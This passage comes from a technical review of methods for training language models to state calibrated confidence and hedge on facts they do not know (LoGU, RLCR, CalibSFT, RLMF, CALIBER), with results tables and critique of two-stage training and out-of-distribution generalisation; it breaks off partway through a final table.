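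They also looked at how the two kinds of training change the model internally. One technique, the logit lens, converts the activations at each layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. Just before the original model wrote its confidence, the late layers favoured high digits for right and wrong answers alike. After training with the score reward, they favoured low digits for many of the wrong answers and less extreme digits for the right ones. Otherwise the activations kept much the same structure. Guo and colleagues conclude that this training sharpens a signal the model already had. This fits Miao and Ungar's finding that activations contain information about accuracy that stated confidence does not reflect.

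Training with the marker changed the model more than training with the score did. The model's activations differed more from the original model's in later layers, and its word probabilities shifted both at the marker and around it. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model acquired a new internal state for signalling risk. But the larger change may simply reflect that the marker is new text that can appear anywhere in a response, while the score only replaces one number with another in a fixed place. Comparing activations before and after training shows where a model changed, but not whether the changed parts produce the warnings. Researchers could test that by altering those activations directly, as Miao and Ungar did to raise and lower a model's stated confidence.

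## Whether two stages are needed, and why the supervised stage comes first

LoGU first fine-tunes a model on examples of doubt and only then trains it to doubt in the right places. The reasoning behind this order is short:

1. Preference and reward training adjust what a model already produces.
2. A model with uncertainty suppression rarely produces doubt.
3. So something else, usually SFT, has to make doubt common first.

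The first premise is nearly true by definition for RL, which learns only from answers that the model samples. If the model writes eight biographies of Leibniz and none of them hedges on the date of his death, no reward can favour that hedge. DPO, however, can learn from preferred answers that the model didn't write. LoGU's preferred answers contain hedges that GPT-4o added, so DPO could in principle teach a model to hedge even if it never does so by itself. DPO's loss doesn't guarantee this, because the loss can also fall when the rejected answer becomes less probable.

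The UNCLE results support the second premise. None of the ten models hedged as much as a tenth of the facts it didn't know, despite instructions to do so. Prompts can still make some expressions of uncertainty more common. RLCR prompts the model for a confidence number, so almost every answer includes one, but the model rarely gives a low one.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that DPO or RL alone cannot make rare expressions of doubt common in a reasonable amount of training. Experiments can test this by skipping the supervised stage.

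### DPO without the supervised stage

Yang and colleagues ran such a test for LoGU. They trained both models with DPO alone and compared them with models trained with SFT and then DPO. FA is again the percentage of plain claims that are correct, and UA is the percentage of hedges that are justified.

| Model and dataset | FA, both stages | FA, DPO only | UA, both stages | UA, DPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
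| Mistral-7B, Bios | 65.4 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 76.6 |
| Mistral-7B, LongFact | 91.3 | 91.8 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| Mistral-7B, WildHallu | 84.4 | 83.4 | 61.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama3-8B, Bios | 71.4 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
| Llama3-8B, LongFact | 91.5 | 90.1 | 47.5 | 42.1 |
| Llama3-8B, WildHallu | 86.0 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 46.7 |

Without SFT, UA was lower in all six comparisons, by about seven points on average, while FA was higher in three and lower in three. Yang and colleagues write that DPO alone significantly decreases performance and that its UA is even lower than that of SFT alone. However, DPO alone had lower UA than SFT alone in only three of the six cases, and it had higher FA in all six.

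The DPO-only models also hedged better than chance, by 14 to 33 points of UA if the untrained model's error rate is a fair estimate of how much it doesn't know. DPO evidently taught these models something about where to hedge, even without a supervised stage first.

The test doesn't measure how often the model hedges, which is what the argument is about. Yang and colleagues say that a model trained only with DPO does not express uncertainty effectively. If it hardly ever hedged, that would support the argument directly. But UA is a percentage of the hedges that appear, so it could be the same for a model that hedges once in ten answers and one that hedges five times in each. High FA doesn't settle the question either, since it may reflect omission.

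The amount of training also differed. The full method included roughly 38,000 supervised examples that the DPO-only models were not trained on, so some of the seven-point gap may come from the amount of training rather than the type. A third group of models, trained with DPO for longer, would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Training on another model's answers

If preference training adjusts a model's existing behaviour, it should work best on that model's own answers. Yang and colleagues tested this by training Llama3-8B on data they built from Mistral-7B's answers. Each cell gives FA, then UA, then the number of false claims per answer.

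| Dataset and stage | Data from Llama | Data from Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Bios, SFT | 58.5 / 69.7 / 11.5 | 46.8 / 69.6 / 14.4 |
| Bios, SFT then DPO | 71.4 / 70.9 / 4.8 | 69.2 / 68.1 / 5.9 |
| LongFact, SFT | 87.4 / 44.8 / 4.5 | 86.7 / 43.2 / 3.9 |
| LongFact, SFT then DPO | 91.5 / 47.5 / 2.4 | 89.9 / 44.1 / 3.2 |
| WildHallu, SFT | 78.9 / 44.6 / 5.4 | 76.5 / 48.2 / 6.3 |
| WildHallu, SFT then DPO | 86.0 / 52.8 / 2.7 | 82.7 / 50.6 / 3.4 |

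After DPO, the Mistral data gave worse results on every measure and every dataset. Yang and colleagues explain that the preference stage has to match doubt to the facts each model doesn't know, which differ between models. The explanation is plausible, but the losses are small, usually two to three points on FA and UA.

They also argue that the supervised stage is less sensitive, because any set of hedged answers can show a model what hedging looks like. UA after SFT fits this argument, since it barely changed on biographies and rose on WildHallu. FA doesn't fit, because it fell on all three datasets, and on biographies it dropped to 46.8%, below Llama's 51.9% before any training.

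SFT on Mistral's data removed more true claims than false ones from Llama's biographies. An untrained Llama biography had about 22 true and 20 false claims, and after SFT it had about 13 true and 14 false. The true counts are calculated from FA and the number of false claims, as before.

A likely reason is that the revised answers state without hedging whatever Mistral got right, including facts that Llama doesn't know. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on new knowledge increased hallucination. The hedges also mark Mistral's errors rather than Llama's. The supervised stage seems to need a model's own answers at least as much as the preference stage does, so a developer can't prepare one set of hedged examples and reuse it for every model.

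### Why a rare confidence value stays rare

The most detailed case for a supervised first stage comes from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which examines the confidence that models state before RL begins. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question in a mathematics training set from three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. In each model, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 0.5, even though Qwen3-8B got about 39% of held-out questions from the same source wrong. Wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

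To show why RL might struggle to change this, Wang and colleagues treat the choice of a confidence value as a choice among separate options. Each option has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and RL moves the logits. The gradient sets the direction and size of each move. When the reward is the negative Brier score, they show that

gradient for a value = its probability × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

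Suppose a model can state only 0.95 or 0.5, and its answer has a 50% chance of being right. Stating 0.5 earns −0.25 on average and stating 0.95 earns −0.4525, so the model should learn to state 0.5. How fast it learns depends on how often it already does:

- If it states 0.5 in 1% of its answers, the average reward is −0.4505 and the gradient towards 0.5 is 0.01 × 0.2005, or about 0.002.
- If it states 0.5 in 20% of its answers, the average reward is −0.412 and the gradient is 0.2 × 0.162, or about 0.032.

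The push towards the better value is about 16 times as strong in the second case, although the question and the reward are the same. In a group of eight sampled answers, the chance that at least one states 0.5 is 8% in the first case and 83% in the second.

Wang and colleagues also calculate how much a narrow range of confidence values worsens the expected Brier score. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right but the model never gives a confidence below 0.9, its expected score is at least 0.25 + 0.4², or 0.41. A model that gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

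This analysis shows that learning starts slowly, but not that it fails. The gradient is zero only if the model never states the better value, and it grows as that value becomes more common. A real network also produces all confidence values with the same weights instead of treating them as separate options, so an update that lowers confidence on one question can lower it on others. And a model can get from 0.95 to 0.5 in steps, each earning a slightly better reward than the last. Only experiments can show whether RL gets there within a normal training run.

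Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards, including those of RLCR and DCPO. During training, calibration error fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. They conclude that the model shifted its confidence overall without learning to tell its right answers from wrong ones. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

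The training curves probably understate the benefit of RL. On the eight mathematics tests used for evaluation, RLCR raised average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. The curves may look worse than these results because the training data excluded questions the model had always or never solved, on which a suitable confidence is easiest to learn.

### Preparing a model with CalibSFT

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is CalibSFT, a supervised stage that spreads out a model's confidence values before RL. It starts from 50 sampled answers to each of about 37,000 mathematics questions. A program checks the answers, and each one gets a confidence target:

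target = ½ × share of the question's answers that were right + ½ × this answer's result (1 or 0)

If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 0.4. Each right answer then gets a target of 0.7 and each wrong one a target of 0.2. A group label like that of Lin and colleagues would give all of them 0.4. Because the success rate and the answer's own correctness have equal weight, every right answer in the dataset has a target at least as high as every wrong one. This would no longer hold if the success rate counted for more.

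The average of the 50 targets is still 0.4. Wang and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a model that had to give one number for the whole question would do best to state its true chance of success. But SFT trains the model to reproduce the digits in the examples, not to optimize such a rule. A model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would learn to write 0.70 about 40% of the time and 0.20 the rest, rather than settle on 0.40. This variation would be a fault in a finished model, but it is useful before RL because training can then compare the rewards for several values.

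Qwen3-8B solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. To balance them, Wang and colleagues drew 349 answers for each of 100 target values, or 34,900 in all. After training on the balanced data, the model placed only 14% of its stated confidences at the two extremes, compared with 76% after training on unbalanced data. Balancing slightly worsened the Brier score (0.173 against 0.166) and AUROC (0.80 against 0.82). They made this comparison before RL, so it doesn't show how much balancing contributes to the final result.

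Each training example keeps the model's own reasoning and answer and replaces only the confidence number. The loss has two halves:

loss = ½ × average loss on reasoning and answer tokens (right answers only) + ½ × average loss on confidence tokens (all answers)

The model thus learns to attach low confidence to its mistakes without learning to repeat them. Averaging the loss separately over the reasoning and the confidence matters because the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and the confidence to only a few. When Wang and colleagues trained on all tokens of all answers with a single average, calibration error after SFT was 0.277. Using separate averages reduced it to 0.169, and also leaving out the reasoning of wrong answers reduced it to 0.142. Training on the confidence tokens alone lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics from 59% to 44%.

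CalibSFT alone can leave a model too cautious, because a balanced training set has an average target of about 0.5, whatever the model's real success rate. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the model was still right 95% of the time, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.31, then fell back to 0.03 after RLCR.

### Results with five RL methods

Wang and colleagues then ran five RL methods (RLCR, DCPO, CoCA, C3RL and Rewarding Doubt) on Qwen3-8B, each with and without CalibSFT. The table gives averages over the eight mathematics tests, first without CalibSFT and then with it.

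| RL method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.145 → 0.086 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% → 67.6% | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.169 → 0.143 |
| CoCA | 63.6% → 65.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.200 → 0.185 |
| DCPO | 64.7% → 64.8% | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.122 → 0.104 |
| C3RL | 65.6% → 66.2% | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.281 → 0.144 |

AUROC rose by at least four points for every method, and accuracy did not fall. Calibration error fell substantially for RLCR and C3RL but only by one to three points for the others. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds and got similar results.

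The averages include some cases where calibration got worse. Calibration error fell in 61 of 80 combinations of method and test, across 16 tests, eight of them outside mathematics. With DCPO, it fell from 0.29 to 0.09 on MinervaMath but rose from 0.10 to 0.15 on the 2026 AIME problems. CalibSFT helped most where RL alone had left the model badly overconfident.

The higher AUROC is useful when the model may decline to answer, because the model can then answer more questions while keeping its error rate below a set limit. Wang and colleagues used half of the mathematics questions to choose a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%, with 95% statistical confidence. On the remaining questions, the model could answer 31% after RLCR alone and 63% when CalibSFT came first. A model that ranked all its right answers above all its wrong ones could have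 answered 82%.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. CalibSFT gave the models a wider range of confidence values. After RLCR alone, the models gave one of their three most common values for 68% of answers, compared with 21% with CalibSFT. But CalibSFT also helped when the model could choose only among "low", "medium" and "high", raising AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80 and slightly reducing calibration error, from 0.177 to 0.159. A fine scale therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement. Learning early to use the lower values for wrong answers may matter just as much.

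### What each stage achieves alone

The same experiments contain the best evidence against the claim that a supervised stage is necessary. These are again averages over the eight mathematics tests:

| Training | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.344 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.142 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.145 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.086 |

RLCR without a supervised stage achieved about three-quarters of the total reduction in calibration error, although it started from a model that almost never stated low confidence. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, RLCR alone left almost no room for a supervised stage to reduce calibration error further. RL can evidently train a model to use more than a narrow range of confidence values. The supervised stage improves the result, especially in separating right answers from wrong ones, but it isn't required.

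SFT alone can also improve confidence estimates considerably. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a smaller set of 5,400 answers with several kinds of confidence target, and did no RL afterwards. Using the success rate for each question as the target lowered the Brier score on the mathematics tests from 0.33 to 0.19, and their own mixed target lowered it to 0.18. Targets based on token probabilities gave 0.24, and targets from a language model that graded each answer gave 0.32. The choice of target made more difference here than adding a CalibSFT stage did for RLCR, whose Brier score fell from 0.144 to 0.128. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning showed that a single stage can also have a large effect by the faithful standard on short answers.

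The comparison between one stage and two is also slightly uneven, because both versions of RLCR had the same number of RL steps, so the version with CalibSFT had more training in total. Fine-tuning took only about 9 GPU-hours, against 127 for RLCR, but sampling 50 answers to every question took another 147. A developer can reuse those samples for several RL methods, and sampling ten answers per question took only 32 GPU-hours. Still, a fairer test would give RLCR alone the same extra computing time, or make its sampling more random so that low values turned up more often.

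There is less evidence on hedges in prose than on numbers. The main comparison is still LoGU's DPO-only test, which does not include a count of hedges. The argument for putting the supervised stage first may well be stronger for hedges, because an unprompted model may write whole biographies without a single hedge for a reward to reinforce, whereas a prompt can make a model attach a number to every answer.

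### Other methods with two stages

Several methods divide training in two for other reasons, and their results say little about whether a model needs examples of doubt first.

In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) teach format and calibration in separate stages. They first fine-tune a model to write its answer and its uncertainty in a fixed layout, so that a program can read both. In the second stage, they sample a group of answers to each question and measure how much the answers disagree. The measure combines similarity of wording with a check on whether the final answers match, so two solutions that read almost alike but end in 52 and 53 count as a disagreement. They then train the model to state an uncertainty that matches the measured disagreement, which makes *SAGE* a method for faithful calibration.

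The second stage then favours whichever statements in the group came closest to the target. Its loss applies only to the words that state uncertainty, so it doesn't directly train the answer. Suppose the target is 0.6 and three sampled answers state uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. With distance from the target as the penalty and a sharpness setting of 0.1, the statement of 0.5 gets 96% of the weight in training. The model moves towards 0.5 and can't learn to state 0.6 until it samples something nearer. The format stage makes statements of uncertainty common but doesn't ensure that they cover a useful range, a problem CalibSFT addresses.

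Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the half of its answers with the least stated uncertainty were right 57% of the time, compared with 46% for the best competing method. On MATH-500, supervised training on question success rates matched their method, at 74%. The supervised calibration methods in this comparison also began from the format-tuned model. The experiment therefore compares second stages and can't show what happens without a first stage.

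*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) separates the confidence score from the wording. Its method, RLMF, uses RL to train a model to put a confidence score on every sentence. Most parts of the reward are familiar: agreement with the model's internal confidence, correctness, factual calibration and format. The new part uses the model's prediction of how well it has done.

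Suppose an answer has ten sentences, and in eight of them the stated score is close to the internal confidence. The answer's true faithfulness is then 0.8. The model, asked to judge itself, might say 0.5. RLMF calculates

self-judgement = 1 − (predicted − true faithfulness)² = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91

If the answer is more faithful than the average of its group, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 plus this number, so the multiplier here is 1.91. It would be 2 for a perfect prediction and 1.36 for a prediction of zero. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no boost, so the model gains nothing by correctly predicting that it did badly. The researchers also use the model's own ratings to choose its training questions. The model rates how well its wording matches its confidence on each question, and they take half of the set from the highest ratings and half from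 the lowest. Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over standard RL.

In the second stage, another language model rewrites the answer, using a list of hedges that suit each sentence's score and instructions about style or audience. Liu and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because RL tends to make a model repeat a few phrases, and faithfulness scores do not penalise repetition. It also lets a developer change the wording for a new audience without retraining. The trained model never has to write a hedge itself, which avoids the problem that a suppressed model's prose contains few hedges. But if the model starts out giving mostly high scores, it still has to produce low ones during RL.

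Rewarding Doubt separates reasoning from confidence. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a first round of RL rewards only correct answers. A second round leaves the reasoning unchanged and trains the stated confidence with a log score, clipped to limit the penalty for a single confident error. DCPO separates the two within each response but trains both at once.

Wang and colleagues' version of Rewarding Doubt with CalibSFT has three stages: RL for accuracy, then SFT on confidence targets, then RL for confidence. Adding CalibSFT improved AUROC about as much here as it did for the other methods. The supervised stage therefore doesn't have to come first, as long as it comes before RL for confidence.

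Running the supervised stage last would also require a fresh set of samples, because its labels describe what the model got right when the researchers sampled its answers, and RL changes that. RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the mathematics tests from 59% to 65%, so targets from before RL would have been too low afterwards. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested the reverse order, so the case against it rests on this reasoning alone.

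## Whether trained hedging generalises to new questions

Developers teach a model to hedge on a fixed set of questions, but its users will ask about other things. Most of the results so far come from test questions that closely resemble the training questions, which makes them a weak guide to how the model will behave in use. An out-of-distribution test changes something between training and testing. The change can be of several kinds:

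- New questions from the same source, such as unseen PopQA questions for a model trained on PopQA. Success shows that the model did more than memorise which answers to hedge.
- A new dataset with the same sort of question. Success shows that the model did not depend on one collection's phrasing or its mix of easy and hard items.
- A new subject, such as chemistry after training on arithmetic. This rules out rules of thumb that hold in only one field, such as doubting every long multiplication.
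- A new answer format, such as one-line answers after training on paragraphs. Here the question is whether hedging depends on the shape of the text.
- A new kind of task, such as summarising a report after training on quiz questions. Success would suggest that the model can judge its own output in general.

Few experiments change only one of these at a time.

A model can also keep hedging in a new field without hedging on the right questions. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in a new field, cannot answer 40 of them correctly, and hedges on 20. If 16 of the hedges are on questions it cannot answer correctly, both the hedging and its accuracy have generalised. If only eight are, the model does no better than chance, because 20 hedges placed at random would also include eight such questions on average.

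Stated percentages can also be too high or too low even when they rank answers correctly. If answers given 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, and answers given 60% are right 40% of the time, the ranking is correct but both percentages are 20 points too high. This would show up in calibration error (ECE) but not in AUROC.

### LoGU on a new dataset

Yang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B with LoGU, then tested them on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. ASQA does not overlap with the three training datasets, but the models still have to write a factual text, so only the dataset is new, not the format or task. The table gives FA (the percentage of plain claims that are right), UA (the percentage of hedges that are justified) and the average number of false and true claims per answer. The counts of true claims are calculated from the other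 figures, as before.

| Version | Mistral, FA / UA | Mistral, false / true | Llama, FA / UA | Llama, false / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3 / – | 4.0 / 9.9 | 77.9 / – | 3.9 / 13.7 |
| Prompt to hedge | 73.4 / 60.7 | 1.7 / 4.8 | 79.3 / 51.7 | 1.7 / 6.6 |
| Self-Refine | 70.3 / 35.2 | 4.4 / 10.3 | 79.2 / 38.7 | 3.3 / 12.6 |
| SFT | 79.9 / 63.2 | 2.5 / 9.9 | 82.4 / 48.8 | 3.2 / 14.8 |
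| SFT, then DPO | 84.3 / 68.9 | 1.6 / 8.4 | 87.3 / 55.2 | 2.0 / 13.9 |

The full method has the highest FA and UA for both models. If the original error rate is a fair estimate of what each model doesn't know, random hedging would give a UA of about 29% for Mistral and 22% for Llama, so both models hedge more accurately than chance. But much of this skill was there before training, since a plain instruction to hedge gave a UA only 8 points lower for Mistral and 3.5 points lower for Llama. For Llama, the instruction also gave a higher UA than the SFT stage and fewer false claims than the full method.

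The prompted models made fewer errors partly because they wrote less. Their answers contained about half as many true claims as the originals, whereas Llama kept all of its true claims after both stages of training and nearly halved its false ones. The tradeoff was worse on the LongFact questions Llama had trained on, where it lost about 18 true claims per answer. ASQA questions are specific, so they probably leave less room to drop facts than requests to write about a broad topic.

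The paper does not report how many hedges the models wrote on ASQA. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that accurate placement of hedges carries over to new questions than that the habit of hedging does.

### Short answers and long answers

UNCLE pairs each request for a paragraph with short questions about the same facts, so researchers can use it to test how format affects hedging. Yang and colleagues trained the same two models in three ways and used UNCLE only for testing.

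Short-DPO used trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question. If all ten were right, the preferred reply was the answer and the rejected reply was a refusal. Otherwise, the preferred reply was a refusal, such as a statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge, and the rejected reply was a wrong answer. Long-DPO used LoGU's paragraphs. Mix-DPO combined 30% short examples with 70% long ones. All three versions went through SFT before DPO, and each used about 40,000 examples for SFT and 20,000 for DPO.

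The table shows three percentages. UUR is the share of unknown facts that the model hedged, KCR is the share of known facts that it stated correctly, and EA is the share of all facts that were either unknown and hedged or known and stated correctly.

| Model and training | Short: UUR | Short: KCR | Short: EA | Long: UUR | Long: KCR | Long: EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, prompt only | 2.4 | 89.2 | 55.8 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 50.7 |
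| Llama3-8B, Short-DPO | 38.6 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 13.4 | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| Llama3-8B, Mix-DPO | 38.1 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 34.2 | 65.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama3-8B, Long-DPO | 71.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 40.7 | 57.6 | 51.1 |
| Mistral-7B, prompt only | 3.5 | 89.7 | 53.8 | 2.2 | 78.9 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Short-DPO | 45.8 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 10.8 | 79.5 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Mix-DPO | 28.1 | 81.9 | 59.5 | 43.1 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
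| Mistral-7B, Long-DPO | 58.1 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 37.8 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

(Mistral's long-answer EA of 47.0 after Short-DPO may be a misprint, since its other scores imply about 51.)

Training on paragraphs led Llama to hedge 71.3% of unknown facts in short answers, far more than training on short answers did. Training on short answers led it to hedge only 13.4% of unknown facts in paragraphs. Mistral shows the same asymmetry. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers helps with short answers but not the reverse.

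UUR alone shows only that the habit carried over. Placement also depends on how often the model hedges facts it knows, which the paper does not print but which follows from UA, UUR and the share of facts each model knows:

| Training and test | Llama: unknown facts hedged | Llama: known facts hedged | Mistral: unknown facts hedged | Mistral: known facts hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-DPO, short answers | 39% | 14% | 46% | 25% |
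| Long-DPO, short answers | 71% | 36% | 58% | 39% |
| Short-DPO, long answers | 13% | 9% | 11% | 7% |
| Long-DPO, long answers | 41% | 17% | 38% | 18% |

The Mistral figures are rougher because the paper's percentages for that model are slightly inconsistent. On short questions, the models trained on paragraphs separated unknown facts from known ones about as well as the models trained on short answers, so some skill in placing hedges carried over from long answers to short ones. Almost none carried over when the models trained on short answers wrote long ones, since they hedged unknown facts only slightly more often than known ones.

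The amount of hedging also changed with the format. After Long-DPO, Llama hedged about a quarter of facts in paragraphs but half in short answers. A developer who tuned the model's hedging for paragraphs would therefore get about twice as much in short answers.

Yang and colleagues suggest that training on paragraphs teaches a model to handle doubt about several facts at once, which makes a single question easy. Simpler explanations are possible. The refusals in the short training data apply to a whole question, so they do not fit into the middle of a biography. The long training data are also closer to UNCLE in subject, since both ask about people and other named things. The test therefore changes the source and subject along with the format.

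Even on the familiar paragraph format, Long-DPO barely improved Llama's EA, because UUR rose but KCR fell sharply. Mix-DPO did best on paragraphs for both models. Yang and colleagues chose its mixture after comparing several ratios, apparently on UNCLE itself, so this result may be inflated. They report that more long data consistently hurt performance on short answers, but this is hard to reconcile with Llama getting its highest short-answer EA from training on long data alone.

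Prompting with ten worked examples had erratic effects. On short questions, it led Llama to hedge 86% of unknown facts but to state only 23% of known ones correctly. With the same kind of prompt, Mistral's EA was 63.6%, almost the same as after Short-DPO.

The paper also charts how often a model hedged the same fact in both formats. This would be the most direct measure of consistency, but the chart's percentages contradict the main results. It shows Llama hedging 43.5% of facts in paragraphs after Short-DPO, whereas the main results imply about 11%.

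### From one subject to another

In Lin and colleagues' early test, GPT-3 was moderately calibrated on new kinds of problem, but all of them were still arithmetic. Later work with RL tested models on questions that differed more from those used in training.

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train one version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and another on mathematics. They evaluated the HotpotQA version on six other tests, covering trivia, science, mathematics and everyday reasoning, and the mathematics version on five tests from other fields. The table gives AUROC, then ECE. The "second model" is a separate model that rates the first model's answers.

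| Training | Familiar questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none (base model) | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary RL | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary RL and second model | 0.66 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none (base model) | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.45 |
| Mathematics: ordinary RL | 0.47 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
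| Mathematics: ordinary RL and second model | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.25 |
| Mathematics: SFT, then RLCR | 0.78 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.18 |

The HotpotQA model ranked its answers almost as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. That is still about half the base model's error, whereas ordinary RL increased the error above the base model's. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error in new domains often remains high in absolute terms. The model also tended to be overconfident in new domains. When it gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them added up to more than 100%.

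A confidence threshold chosen on one subject may therefore fail on another. If a model is set to decline whenever its confidence is below 70%, and its confidence runs 20 points too high in a new field, it will give some answers that have only a 50% chance of being right. If the model still assigns higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right, the developer could use a small graded sample from the new field to correct the numbers without retraining the model.

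The second model lost much more of its skill. After training on mathematics, its AUROC was 0.78 on familiar problems but only 0.55 on other subjects, close to guessing. It had apparently learned what mistakes in mathematics look like. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR carries over better because the same model answers and rates itself, must keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and writes out its doubts before giving a number. Only the last reason has been tested directly. Without the written analysis, the HotpotQA model's calibration error on new subjects rose from 0.21 to 0.26, so the analysis accounts for a small part of the gap between RLCR and ordinary RL.

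A short supervised stage before RLCR improved calibration on new subjects but reduced accuracy there. The stage used 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Accuracy on new subjects was 43.8% with the supervised stage, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone and 47.8% for the base model. Damani and colleagues suspect that the supervised stage made the model forget some of what it knew. Testing only on familiar questions would miss this drop, because accuracy on mathematics was almost the same with and without the supervised stage.

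Calibration can be better on new subjects than on the training dataset. When the researchers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Qwen3-8B, calibration error was 0.17 on the new tests and 0.23 on HotpotQA. With OLMo-2-7B, it was 0.20 on the new tests and 0.09 on HotpotQA. The comparison depends partly on how hard the training questions are, and the researchers had deliberately removed evidence from many of them.

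CalibSFT also used only mathematics for training. Wang and colleagues found that it usually lowered calibration error on their tests, half of which were in other fields.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model on subjects further from those it was trained on. The model states its confidence once before it reasons and again after it answers. RL trains the first number to match the share of sampled answers to the question that are right, and the second to match whether the particular answer is right. The researchers trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

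The table shows the change from the starting model, which had learned only the output format. This change is calculated from the confidence the model states after its answer. The accuracy figures are for the trained model.

| Test | 7B: accuracy | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | 78% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 82% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
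| GPQA | 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

On GPQA, the smaller model's calibration error fell by more than three-quarters, but the model was no better than before at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had learned to state lower confidence overall. Its Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by stating 38% confidence for every answer.

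The larger model did learn to discriminate on GPQA, and its improvement on TriviaQA was the largest in the table. Model size may be the reason, but the two models also have different architectures and starting points, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Finlay and colleagues treat SimpleQA as a separate case because every method they tried was right on only about 5% of its questions, which makes the scores less certain. The results are also poor in absolute terms. If the trained 7B model was overconfident at every level, its calibration error of 0.296 means its stated confidence averaged about 35%, while it was right 5% of the time. Always stating 5% would have given a better Brier score than the trained model's (about 0.05 against 0.163). At 30 billion parameters, a simplified version of DCPO had a lower calibration error than CALIBER (0.374 against 0.399) but a worse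 AUROC (0.599 against 0.673).

The researchers also swapped the two training targets, so that the early number had to match the individual answer and the late number had to match the question's success rate. With the 7B model, the swap made almost no difference to calibration error on mathematics (0.024 against 0.028). On SimpleQA, the swapped version's error was 0.529, compared with 0.296 for the standard version. CALIBER had the lower error in all six comparisons on new subjects. Two training methods can therefore perform equally well on familiar questions but very differently on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who tests them only on familiar questions has little basis for predicting which will generalise better.

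### One training set and ten tests

The widest test measured faithful rather than factual calibration. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with RLMF on 2,000 PopQA questions, then tested them on ten datasets. These included PopQA, school and competition mathematics, general knowledge examinations, and sets designed to study hallucinations and unanswerable questions. An earlier supervised stage had taught the models the output format across tasks, so only the confidence training was limited to PopQA.

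The researchers scored the models with a revised form of cMFG, which corrects for models whose internal confidence covers a narrow range. A score of 1 is best. The table shows PopQA separately from the average of the other nine tests.

| Training | Llama: PopQA | Llama: other nine | Qwen3: PopQA | Qwen3: other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
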